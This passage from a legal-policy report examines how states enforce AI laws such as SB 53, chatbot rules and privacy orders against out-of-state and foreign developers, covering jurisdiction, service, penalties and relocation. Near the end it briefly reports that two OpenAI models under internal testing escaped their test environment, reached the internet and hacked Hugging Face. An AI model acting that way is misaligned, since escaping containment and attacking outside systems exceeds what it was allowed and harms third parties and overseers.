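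Manitoba's government-owned gambling company sued the companies behind Bodog, an offshore gambling site, which never appeared in court. On 26 May 2025 a judge ordered them to block people in Manitoba, according to Manitoba Liquor & Lotteries' *Bodog Blocked From Operating in Manitoba*. By 25 June Bodog's website said it accepted players from across Canada except residents of Manitoba, Quebec and Nova Scotia, according to Canadian Gaming Business' *Bodog muzzles itself in Manitoba after court injunction* (2025). A province can therefore get a service's operator to block users by location even where it has no power to demand a block from internet providers.

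State blocking orders in the United States have faced other problems. A 2002 Pennsylvania law let the attorney general make internet providers block child sexual abuse material. In *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004), a federal judge found that providers trying to block fewer than 400 sites had also blocked more than a million innocent ones, mainly because unrelated sites often shared an IP address. He struck down the law on free-speech and Commerce Clause grounds. An order to block a site such as Hugging Face would be similarly broad, because it hosts far more lawful models and data than dangerous ones.

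### State chatbot laws

The states' newest rules for hosted AI concern companion chatbots, which simulate a friend, partner or confidant. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), are to tell users that the chatbot isn't human, have a procedure for mental-health crises and give minors extra protection, such as blocking sexual content and prompting breaks. Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 take effect in January 2027. At least eleven states had passed companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*.

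These chatbot laws are much easier to apply to open-weight models than the frontier laws are. Eichen explains in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* that they all regulate the operator, whoever makes the chatbot available to the public, regardless of the model it uses. A start-up that builds a companion chatbot on Kimi K3 has the same duties as one that pays for access to Claude, however much computing Moonshot used to train K3.

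Oregon and Washington define an operator as someone who makes an AI companion available, or controls access to one, "for users in the respective state", in the words of Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). This works as a nexus clause for a hosted service, which can look up where its users are and block users in that state if it doesn't want to comply.

The laws differ in scope. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover nearly any public chatbot that mainly simulates human conversation, while some other states cover only companion chatbots. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) notes that Oregon and Washington also regulate design, including features that keep people engaged. MultiState's June 2026 map shows that some states require reminders every three hours for minors, while others require them every hour for minors and every three hours for adults.

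A company could handle these differences by looking up each user's state or by sending everyone hourly reminders that they are talking to a machine. Like the honest subject line required by Washington's spam law, these reminders cost little and are legal everywhere, so a law requiring them should be fairly safe from a Commerce Clause challenge even when a company can't tell where a user is. Rules that forbid a whole type of service are different, because a company that can't separate its users by state might have to withdraw the service nationwide.

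### AI services that already differ by state

In August 2025, Illinois passed a law that forbids companies to offer AI therapy "to the public in this State" unless a licensed professional conducts it, as quoted in AEI's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy*. In response, Ash, an app advertised as the first AI designed for therapy, blocked people in Illinois from setting up a profile, according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025). The block was still in place that October, when Fortune (2025) described the app's message urging Illinois users to complain to their legislators.

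In the message, Ash's maker argued that the law had banned apps like Ash and left unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the pornography studies found something similar. Ash, a specialised app, left Illinois, but people there could still discuss their problems with a general chatbot. The law may nevertheless keep companies from selling a chatbot to Illinois residents as a substitute for a therapist.

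A company can also change how it describes its service instead of changing the service. Newsday reported that Earkick's website had called its chatbot an "empathetic AI counselor" but by the autumn of 2025 was calling it a "chatbot for self care". Whether the Illinois law covers a chatbot depends on what it does as well as how it is labeled.

Quartz (2026) counted six states that had dealt with mental-health chatbots in four ways by July 2026. Illinois and Nevada banned AI therapy, Utah required disclosure and privacy protections, and New York required chatbots to direct users at risk of self-harm to help. Texas and Pennsylvania used older consumer-protection and medical-licensing laws. The same chatbot could be legal in Utah and illegal in Illinois, so its operator has to know which state a user is in or leave out therapy features everywhere.

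Larger companies can also separate their users by location. In January 2026, after a worldwide scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, xAI said it would block users from generating images of people in revealing clothing in places where this was illegal. California had just announced an investigation. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that a separate block on altering photos of real people applied worldwide, but PBS News' *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026) described that block as limited by location too.

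xAI did not name the places where it considered the images illegal, as Pakistan Today (2026) noted. A state attorney general could find out whether the block worked there by testing Grok from an ordinary home connection.

The chatbot laws offer less protection to someone who runs a companion at home. If the user downloaded a general open-weight model and told it to act as a friend, nobody else operates the chatbot, so no company can send reminders or notice a crisis. It is less clear whether the laws apply to a hobbyist who publishes weights fine-tuned to play a romantic partner. Oregon or Washington could argue that the hobbyist made a companion available to users in the state, but most of the duties depend on continuing contact with those users, which ends once they have the file.

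## Bringing distant developers to court and enforcing orders

To penalise a developer under any of these laws, a state must first bring the developer before a court. A developer in another state or country can object that the court has no power over it, and can win on that ground even if it plainly broke a valid law.

### What counts as a contact with a state

*International Shoe* requires an absent defendant to have minimum contacts with the state, and some contacts are strong enough to support any lawsuit. A corporation is "at home" where it is incorporated and where it has its headquarters. Courts there have general jurisdiction, so anyone can sue it there over events anywhere in the world. A branch office does not normally create general jurisdiction.

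Elsewhere, a court needs specific jurisdiction, which has three requirements:

- the defendant deliberately did business in the state or directed its conduct there
- the claim arises out of or relates to those contacts
- it is fair to make the defendant defend itself there.

The first requirement protects companies from lawsuits in places they never chose. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a British company's machine injured a worker in New Jersey. The company used an Ohio distributor and wanted to sell throughout the United States, but at most four of its machines had ended up in New Jersey. The US Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear the worker's claim.

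*Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) made the second requirement easier to meet. A woman died in Montana when a tyre on her Ford Explorer failed. Ford had first sold the car in Washington State, and later owners brought it to Montana, so Ford argued that its Montana business had not caused the crash. The Court unanimously ruled against Ford, holding that the claim related to Ford's Montana business because the company had advertised, sold and serviced the same model there for years.

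The Ford ruling could help a state bring developers of open-weight models to court. Suppose a developer sells Illinois residents access to a model and also publishes the weights, and someone uses a downloaded copy to harm a person in Chicago. The developer did not send that copy to Illinois, but it has built a market there for the same model, as Ford had in Montana. But the Court said it was not considering internet transactions, so the comparison may fail.

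A company can also consent to a court's power. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania treat a railway's registration to do business as consent to any lawsuit there. A state could try the same with AI developers, but a developer that never registers would not have given this consent.

### *Pavlovich* and *Briskin*

The closest precedent on publishing a file is the Supreme Court of California's *Pavlovich v. Superior Court of Santa Clara County* (2002). Matthew Pavlovich had led a project at Purdue University in Indiana to let Linux computers play DVDs. In October 1999 the source code of DeCSS, the DVD-unlocking program at issue in *Corley*, was posted on the project's website. A licensing body in California sued him there for misusing trade secrets, although by then he lived in Texas.

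Pavlovich had no property, bank account or customers in California. The website was a single page of text and links, and there was no evidence that any Californian had downloaded the code.

The licensing body argued that he knew the program would hurt the film and computer industries, which have a large presence in California. It relied on *Calder v. Jones* (1984), in which the US Supreme Court let an actress sue in California over an article that journalists had prepared in Florida. The article was about her life in California, where she suffered most of the harm.

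The California court called the question close but ruled for Pavlovich by four votes to three. The majority held that a defendant must aim his conduct at a state, and that knowing harm will occur there is not enough. Otherwise, it reasoned, plaintiffs connected to the potato industry could sue any defendant in Idaho. Justice Marvin Baxter dissented because Pavlovich's project had set out to defeat the protection used by industries he knew were in California.

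The majority also noted that the licensing body could still sue in Indiana or Texas, and it did not decide what should happen when a plaintiff has no other court. California could raise that question in a suit against a developer in Beijing, since a Chinese court is very unlikely to hear a claim for penalties under SB 53.

The Ninth Circuit took a broader view of online contacts in *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025). Shopify, a Canadian company, processes payments for online shops. Brandon Briskin alleged that the company installed tracking software on his device in California, then collected and sold his data. Shopify argued that it operated nationwide and had not singled out California.

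Most judges on the larger panel that reheard the case rejected this defence and overruled several earlier decisions supporting it. *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog that criticises the ruling, reports that the judges thought requiring special targeting would have a "perverse effect", because a company could direct its business at every state and then deny targeting any of them. Public Citizen's *En Banc Ninth Circuit Rejects Differential Targeting Requirement for E-Commerce Personal Jurisdiction* quotes the court's alternative test, which depends on whether an interactive platform's contacts with the state were its own choice or "random, isolated, or fortuitous".

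The two rulings can coexist because Shopify allegedly took data from a device it knew was in California, while Pavlovich's project posted a web page for visitors to find. But the courts gave different weight to a defendant's claim that it treats the whole world alike.

California would normally enforce SB 53 in its own state courts, where *Pavlovich* is binding and *Briskin* is only persuasive. Out-of-state defendants can often move a case to federal court because the parties are from different states or countries, but they can't do so on that basis when the plaintiff is a state.

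### Three developers

California can most easily enforce its law against a developer headquartered in San Francisco. The state's courts have general jurisdiction over the company, and officials can serve papers at its office and demand documents from its staff. If the company had only a sales office in San Francisco, California could still sue over a missing safety framework for a model sold in the state.

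California can also move quickly. It served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September 2026 and sued the company 47 days later over the attack on Hugging Face. The state seeks court orders to change OpenAI's practices and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. That is a defence on the facts. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so it has little chance of avoiding the court's jurisdiction.

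A developer in Seattle that sells model access to Californians is almost as easy to sue. It knowingly makes contracts with them and exchanges data with them every day. Even the court in *Pavlovich* accepted that such repeated online business creates jurisdiction.

OpenAI is being sued outside its home state of California. Eight states sued it in their own courts on 14 October 2026, alleging that it had deceptively marketed ChatGPT as safe (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Texas sued nine days later, seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and an order that OpenAI get a court-appointed expert's approval for new models (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). All these suits rely on general consumer-protection laws.

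The Seattle developer would have a better defence if California sued it over a model it used only inside its offices. It has many customers in California, but the claim might not relate to anything it did for them.

California would probably lose a jurisdiction dispute with a Beijing company that only posts free weights. The company takes no money or data from Californians, and the download site handles the transfer. The state could offer stronger evidence than in *Pavlovich* by using the site's records to show thousands of Californian downloads. But the company could answer that strangers chose to download the file, and that under *Nicastro* even wanting to serve the whole country does not amount to targeting one state.

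Few leading developers are that distant. Moonshot also sells access to its models, and the Kimi K3 licence requires large hosts to reach a separate agreement with it. If Moonshot had paying customers or a licensed host in California, it would look more like the Seattle company, and the Ford ruling might then allow a claim about the downloaded weights too.

Some foreign companies can still get claims dismissed in the Ninth Circuit after *Briskin*. Federal courts in two of the circuit's states, Arizona and Idaho, dismissed injury claims against a Chinese electric vehicle maker for lack of jurisdiction, according to the company's law firm, Reed Smith. The Arizona court ruled in December 2025, eight months after *Briskin*.

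### Serving papers in China

A plaintiff must formally deliver the lawsuit to the defendant, a step called service. To serve a company in China, the plaintiff must usually follow the Hague Service Convention, a treaty under which the plaintiff sends the papers to a Chinese government authority for delivery. China objects to service by post.

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued the Chinese AI developer MiniMax in September 2025, alleging that its image and video generator, Hailuo AI, copied their characters. Specialists told the studios that serving the lawsuit in China and Singapore could take eight to 24 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*. In December the judge threatened to dismiss the case because 90 days had passed since filing.

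*Disney v. Minimax case marches on as Disney served Quinn Emanuel attorneys* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that MiniMax's American lawyers then agreed to accept the papers. A developer that wants American customers has some reason to appear and defend itself, but one that doesn't could have insisted on the slow route.

Serving a lawsuit by email is faster but legally risky. The owner of the "Baby Shark" trademarks emailed its lawsuit to dozens of Chinese businesses and won default judgments against many that did not reply. Two of them came to court and argued that email service was unlawful, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Smart Study Co., LTD v. Shenzhenshixindajixieyouxiangongsi*.

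A foreign company with an American subsidiary is easier to serve. In *Volkswagenwerk AG v. Schlunk* (1988), the Supreme Court let a plaintiff in Illinois serve the German carmaker through its American subsidiary, without using the Hague Service Convention.

In May 2026 the judge in the MiniMax case ruled that he had jurisdiction over the Shanghai company. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), a summary of the decision, attributes this to the company's filings with the US trademark office. That reasoning would be less useful to a state. Federal procedure lets a court count a foreign company's contacts with the whole country when the claim is under federal law, such as copyright, and no single state's courts would have jurisdiction over the company. A claim under SB 53 is under California law, so the state would have to show contacts with California, and a federal trademark filing is weak evidence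 of those.

### Collecting a penalty

If California won a $1 million penalty against a company with a bank account in San Francisco, it could take the money from the account. If the company had assets only in Texas, California would have to ask a Texas court for help. The Constitution makes states honour each other's ordinary civil judgments, but it is less clear whether they must honour penalties owed to another state. In *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance Co.* (1888), the Supreme Court refused to help Wisconsin collect a penalty from a Louisiana insurer that had failed to file required reports. Later decisions weakened the Court's reasoning but did not clearly settle the question. A large American developer would probably pay anyway, because it has customers and a reputation to protect in California.

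Collecting from a developer in China is much harder. Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments between private parties, but courts in most countries refuse to collect another government's fines. An order to change a model or publish a document would be harder still to enforce there.

A developer with no assets, staff or customers in the United States can ignore a lawsuit there. The court may then enter a default judgment, but the developer can still argue later that the judgment is void because the court never had jurisdiction.

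A valid judgment could still become useful if the developer later opened an office or sold its service in the United States. California might also seize money that a local host owed the developer under a licence. A court order can bind people, such as sales agents, who knowingly help a defendant disobey it. That rule would be difficult to use against a company that had already downloaded the weights and was running them for its own customers, so the state would have to regulate that company directly.

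### Texas and DeepSeek

Texas has the best-documented state action against a Chinese AI developer. On 14 February 2025, Attorney General Ken Paxton announced an investigation of DeepSeek and said he had notified the company that its platform violated Texas privacy law. He sent formal demands to Google and Apple for their analysis of DeepSeek's app and any documents DeepSeek had given them before its release, according to Hunton's *Texas AG Alleges DeepSeek Violates Texas Privacy Law*. Both companies have offices in Texas and would find it hard to ignore him. The investigation concerned data the app collected, so it would not have affected a Texan running downloaded weights at home.

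In February 2026 Paxton sued several companies with alleged Chinese ties, none of them AI developers. One suit, against PDD and WhaleCo, the companies behind the shopping app Temu, sought up to $10,000 per violation, or $250,000 if the violation targeted customers aged 65 or older (Bloomberg Government's *Texas AG Paxton Files Data Harvesting Suit Against PDD, WhaleCo* (2026)). Another named Shein's American company, Shein US Services LLC (Bloomberg Government's *Shein Challenged by Texas Over Product and Data Safety Concerns* (2026)). Suing an American affiliate avoids much of the trouble of serving a foreign defendant and collecting a judgment, but a developer that only uploads files may not have an American affiliate.

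An attorney general who pursues a distant company may also have to defend a lawsuit in that company's home state, as New Jersey's did when the Fifth Circuit revived Defense Distributed's suit in Texas.

SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites, so California can check without a subpoena whether DeepSeek or Moonshot has posted them. A missing document would not prove a violation, since the companies' models may fall below the law's computing threshold. To find out whether they do, the state would need training records that are probably in China.

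### Clearview AI and three Canadian provinces

The Clearview AI case shows how much a Canadian province can do against a foreign company that resists. Clearview, an American company, copies photographs of faces from public websites and turns each face into a numerical code. Police forces upload a picture of someone, and the software finds matches. Its database grew from about three billion images in 2017 to 30 billion by 2023.

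The privacy commissioners of British Columbia, Alberta, Quebec and Canada began a joint investigation of Clearview AI in early 2020. Clearview stopped serving Canadian clients that July. In February 2021 the commissioners concluded that it had broken privacy law in all four jurisdictions. The federal commissioner could not issue orders, but the provincial ones could, as Scassa explains in *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation*. The three provincial commissioners ordered Clearview to correct its practices, and it challenged each order in court.

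British Columbia's December 2021 order barred Clearview from offering the service to clients in the province. It also required the company to make "best efforts" both to stop collecting and using images of people there without their consent and to delete the ones it had.

The Court of Appeal for British Columbia upheld the order in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* on 18 February 2026. Under Canada's constitution, a provincial law can apply to an outside company only if the company has a "real and substantial connection" to the province. A court considers the company's relationship to the province, the subject of the law, and whether applying the law would be fair to the company and respectful of other governments.

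Clearview marketed its software in British Columbia until July 2020 and accepted that this was a sufficient connection for that period. It argued that the province lost its authority when the company left. Justice Iyer disagreed, because a regulator can still make orders about the future based on what a company did before leaving.

Iyer also found a connection in what Clearview did afterwards. Clearview said that its software gathered faces without regard to location, so any collection from British Columbia was incidental and the company could not exclude people there. She reasoned from this that if Clearview's business depended on collecting faces from everywhere, access to British Columbia was essential to it. She added that if the law did not apply, companies that gather personal information worldwide would be immune from local privacy laws.

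Clearview warned that many governments might regulate the same conduct. Iyer relied on a 2023 Supreme Court of Canada decision about securities fraud, which had called such overlap "a feature, not a flaw".

Her reasoning resembles *Briskin*, because in both cases a company failed to escape local law by treating every place alike. But Canadian courts use a more flexible test to decide whether a province's law applies than the one they use to decide whether a court can hear a private lawsuit.

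The ruling would help a province regulate a foreign AI developer that systematically collects residents' personal information for training. It would be less useful against a developer whose only link to the province is that somebody there runs its model. Blakes' *Connections Matter* (2026) reports that the same court held in *Airbnb v. Ware* that a foreign company's relationship with other defendants is not enough by itself to establish jurisdiction.

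Clearview claimed that it could not exclude people in British Columbia, but to resolve litigation in Illinois, it had agreed to take steps to stop collecting Illinois residents' images and to keep clients' searches from examining those it already held. The court noted that Clearview had not explained why it could not do the same in British Columbia. Biometric Update's *Canadian court upholds Clearview biometric data ban* reports a partial answer, that even the Illinois measures would not fully satisfy the commissioners. That could be true, since a photograph often does not show where someone lives, but it does not explain why Clearview refused to take partial measures, which "best efforts" would require.

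A more likely reason is that an American court could punish Clearview for breaking a promise made in Illinois. British Columbia would need an American court's help to seize the company's assets or make it delete files, and American courts do not usually enforce foreign governments' penalties.

Clearview had already left the Canadian market before the orders, and it has stayed out. It refused to stop collecting images or to delete them. The court ruled more than four years after the order and found that Clearview had continued collecting images from people in British Columbia after July 2020.

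Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada in April 2026 for permission to appeal in the British Columbia case, and the court had not decided by 4 June (docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia*, 2026). In Alberta, a judge upheld that province's order in 2025 after finding a real and substantial connection there too, and the Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for 9 October 2026 (OIPC Alberta, *Judicial Reviews*, 2021). After the February decision, the Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface* noted that Quebec's courts had ruled on Clearview's request to keep documents confidential but not on the order itself. Clearview was also still fighting a British fine and deletion order in October 2026 (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026).

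Clearview controls its database, so it could delete the images if forced to, unlike a developer that has already published its weights.

### Which developers are most exposed

| Rank | Developer | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Has its headquarters in the state | The courts can hear any claim against it, and its staff, records and money are within reach |
| 2 | Sells access to residents from another US state | Its sales create jurisdiction over related claims, and it has American assets and customers to lose |
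| 3 | Is foreign but has a US subsidiary or assets, and sells to residents | The state can probably serve papers and collect money in the United States, but key staff and records may be abroad |
| 4 | Is foreign and sells to residents online, with no US assets | Jurisdiction is likely, but the state's main leverage is the developer's wish to keep its customers |
| 5 | Only posts free weights from another US state | *Pavlovich* favors the developer, though a valid judgment would be easier to enforce than one against a foreign company |
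| 6 | Only posts free weights from abroad | Jurisdiction is doubtful, service is slow and there is nothing in the United States to seize |

The order of the fourth and fifth places is debatable, because a foreign company with online customers is easier to sue but harder to collect from than an American one that only posts weights. The foreign company ranks higher because a state can threaten its income even if it never collects a fine, for example by seeking orders that affect its app or payments. A developer that only posts weights has no such income in the state.

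## Relocation, withheld releases and de facto national standards

A state's power over a developer depends largely on connections to the state that the developer can change. The developer can train its next model elsewhere, move its headquarters, block local users or withhold a product. Doing any of these to avoid a stricter jurisdiction's rules is called jurisdictional arbitrage.

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described two opposite results of competition between jurisdictions. In the "Delaware effect", named after the state where most large American companies incorporate, companies move to the place with the weakest rules, and other places relax theirs to keep up. In the "California effect", a large market sets the standard for everyone. California limited car exhaust more strictly than other states did, carmakers would not give up Californian buyers, and federal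 limits later rose to match. Wharton suggests that SB 53 could let California set the standard for AI in a similar way.

### When one market sets the standard

Vogel's main condition is a market too large and rich for producers to leave. Strict rules also spread more easily when some producers support them, often because they can comply more cheaply than their rivals. The law professor Anu Bradford later listed five conditions for the "Brussels effect", in which European Union rules change what companies do worldwide even if no other government adopts them.

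| Bradford's condition | Closed models | Open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving the market costs more than complying | Yes, because the developer would lose paying customers | Only if the developer also sells access |
| The government can enforce its rules | Partly | Hardly at all against a developer abroad with no local business |
| The rules are stricter than those elsewhere | Stricter than in other states, looser than in the EU | The same, but the leading models are probably below the computing threshold |
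| The target of the rules cannot move away | Users stay, but staff and training can move | Users stay, but can get the file without dealing with the developer |
| One version costs less than several | Yes for training and safety plans, no for many features | Yes, because everyone downloads the same file |

California is trying to strengthen enforcement. Attorney General Rob Bonta said in February 2026 that his office was "beefing up" its expertise through a new AI oversight programme, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

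The third condition casts doubt on the idea that California sets the standard. The EU's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any state law. A developer that already complies with the EU's rules may have to change little to comply with California's.

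Whether the last condition holds depends on the rule. A company will usually train one model and write one safety plan, but xAI's promise to block certain Grok images only where they are illegal shows that a hosted service can vary by place. Open weights can't. A developer that changes a model before release to satisfy California changes it for everyone who downloads it, at least until someone reverses the change. If the developer ignores California, the state has no separate version of its own.

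### What a move would achieve

Companies can incorporate in Delaware without moving anyone there, because the law of the state of incorporation governs relations between a company's managers and shareholders. None of the three frontier laws depends on where a developer is incorporated, so new paperwork would achieve nothing. Other moves would achieve more. Suppose a large San Francisco developer with a closed model, sold nationwide, took the following steps in order:

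| Step | SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trains its next model in Texas | Still applies | Still applies, because New Yorkers use the model |
| Moves its headquarters and staff to Texas | Still applies as worded, but California can no longer sue over everything the company does | Still applies |
| Blocks users in California and New York | Still applies as worded, but the company has a strong constitutional objection | No longer applies if nobody develops or runs the model in New York |

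The duties in Illinois's SB 315 would follow California's, except for registration, which would follow New York's. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says that in practice the laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, wherever it is based.

A rule that covered only models developed in California would be easier to escape, but moving the training run might not be enough. Developers already train in distant data centres while their engineers design and supervise the work from San Francisco, so a court could find that part of the development still happened in California. To escape the rule, the company would have to move its engineers too, and many of them might prefer to join a competitor.

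Relocating would most help a company avoid rules on internal use, because California's constitutional case for regulating a model is weakest when the model never leaves Texas. If the company wanted to sell the model in California, it would again be subject to the state's rules.

### Moves and threats to move

Few companies have blamed a move on AI law. The best-known possible case is Palantir, a data-analysis company that moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in 2026. PYMNTS reported that Palantir had named Colorado's first AI act in its securities filings as a possible burden. That doesn't establish that the act caused the move, and leaving Denver would not have freed Palantir from the act, because it covered developers that did business in Colorado. The chief executive of Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company, also said his company might leave Colorado, but he was complaining about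 regulatory delay more generally.

Taxes and other grievances explain more of the departures from California than AI laws do. *Missing Link*, from heise online, connects recent moves by Google's founders and the investor Peter Thiel to a proposed wealth tax. Many of the entities the founders moved manage private assets such as yachts, and Google itself stayed in California.

OpenAI, by contrast, has committed to stay in California. When it restructured in 2025, it needed to satisfy Attorney General Bonta, who oversees charitable assets in the state, and the commitment was one of the concessions he obtained (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Few states have that kind of leverage, which came from OpenAI's origins as a charity.

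Threatening to leave a state seems to work better than leaving, so arbitrage can weaken a law even if no company moves. Wong (2025), in *State Yields on AI Laws*, reported that California's technology companies had threatened to leave unless politicians dropped restrictive AI bills, and that activists thought the tactic had worked. Governor Newsom rejected a bill on children's use of companion chatbots that year after the industry fought it. A legislature can't easily tell whether a company is bluffing, and it could lose a lot of tax revenue if it guesses wrong.

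### Licences that exclude a region

A developer can also withhold a model from one place. Meta has done this in the EU with Llama 4 and the multimodal versions of Llama 3.2, which handle images as well as text. Their licences give no rights to people who live in the EU or companies based there, though people in the EU may still use products that others build on the models. In 2024 Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation for its decision to withhold multimodal models. Licences for several of Tencent's Hunyuan models go further by excluding the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea and forbidding anyone to use the models or their outputs there.

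The weights work just as well in Paris as in Chicago. A bank in Paris will probably obey the licence because Meta could sue it, while a hobbyist or a criminal may download a copy from a mirror. The exclusion mostly deprives careful users of the model and does little to reduce misuse.

A licence clause that excludes a territory can help the developer. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU and another company brings the model there as part of a product, that company takes on the duties of the model's provider. The American frontier laws contain no such transfer. If Meta excluded New York and someone ran the model there anyway, the RAISE Act as worded would still cover the model. The clause might help Meta argue that it had not directed its conduct at New York, but a licence alone would not change the duties.

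### Frameworks under SB 53

The largest developers have stayed in California and published compliance and governance frameworks. Anthropic issued a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, and Crowell & Moring describes it as expressly designed to fit all three states.

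These frameworks apply nationwide in practice. SB 53 requires what Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* calls an "enterprise-wide" framework, so a company can't confine its promises to Californian users. A safeguard built into the model also protects people in Ohio, though Ohio's attorney general can't sue under California's law. Ohio might be able to use its own consumer-protection law if the company made false claims in the framework.

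A company that writes a separate document for state law could put its minimum commitments there and keep more ambitious ones in a voluntary policy, which regulators might not be able to enforce under SB 53.

### The complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation of a breach in February 2026, claiming that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The company's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required such models to have safeguards against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden abilities.

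OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company concluded from indirect tests and expert judgment that the model lacked that autonomy, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the original wording did not look ambiguous to him.

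The dispute exposes a weakness in letting companies write their own rules. OpenAI claimed only to have explained what its framework already meant, not to have changed it. If courts accepted such explanations whenever the wording was unclear, companies would benefit from writing vaguely, whereas reading unclear promises against the company that wrote them would encourage clear writing. No court has decided which approach applies.

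A second complaint followed in September, when the Midas Project said that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including one on loss of control, but had not done so for its new Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This allegation should be easier to check, because outsiders can see whether the assessments have been published.

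California has not announced a penalty for either alleged breach. Bonta's office told Fortune in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), published by ARI, a group that favors stronger AI rules, had predicted this difficulty. The state has no routine inspections, so it depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

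### An attack that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Under the law, for example, a loss of control is reportable only if someone is hurt.

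California investigated anyway, and Bonta's office said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law more broadly (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). The state's November lawsuit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public (California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). The suit relies on unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which are less precise about AI than SB 53 but don't require 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

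### Where the 40 percent comes from

Supporters of Illinois's law say it completes a national standard. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market but only about 20 percent of the population. The lawmakers gave no source or method for the estimate.

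The population figure is easy to reproduce, in millions of people:

(39 + 20 + 13) ÷ 340 ≈ 21 percent

The three states produce about a quarter of the country's economic output, so neither measure gets close to the 40 percent figure, which is best treated as a political estimate. The lawmakers may have counted AI companies' sales or jobs by where the companies are located, which would give California a lot of weight. If so, the figure is not a suitable measure of the California effect, which depends on where the customers are.

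The argument holds even if the figure is below 40 percent. A closed developer is unlikely to give up a fifth of its potential American customers, including much of the technology and finance industries, to avoid publishing a safety plan.

### Is it already a national standard?

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* argues that the three laws have effectively become one, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else. Some differences remain, such as the Illinois rule that large developers must send monthly updates to employees who report concerns anonymously. But Crowell & Moring think the main duties are similar enough for a single compliance programme.

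The resemblance is deliberate. Illinois lawmakers were seeking a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists, according to Schweikert in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. OpenAI uses the term "reverse federalism" for getting several states to pass matching laws when there is no federal one, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The company also negotiated over California's new chatbot law, known as Adam's Law after a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that this law could also become a national standard.

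Companies helped decide what the standard would leave out. Mary Edly-Allen, the Illinois senator behind SB 315, had first sponsored a bill that also required plans to protect children from chatbot harms. Moore (2026) reported in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* that she switched to SB 315 after negotiations identified "recommendations and red lines". Anthropic had supported the stricter earlier bill.

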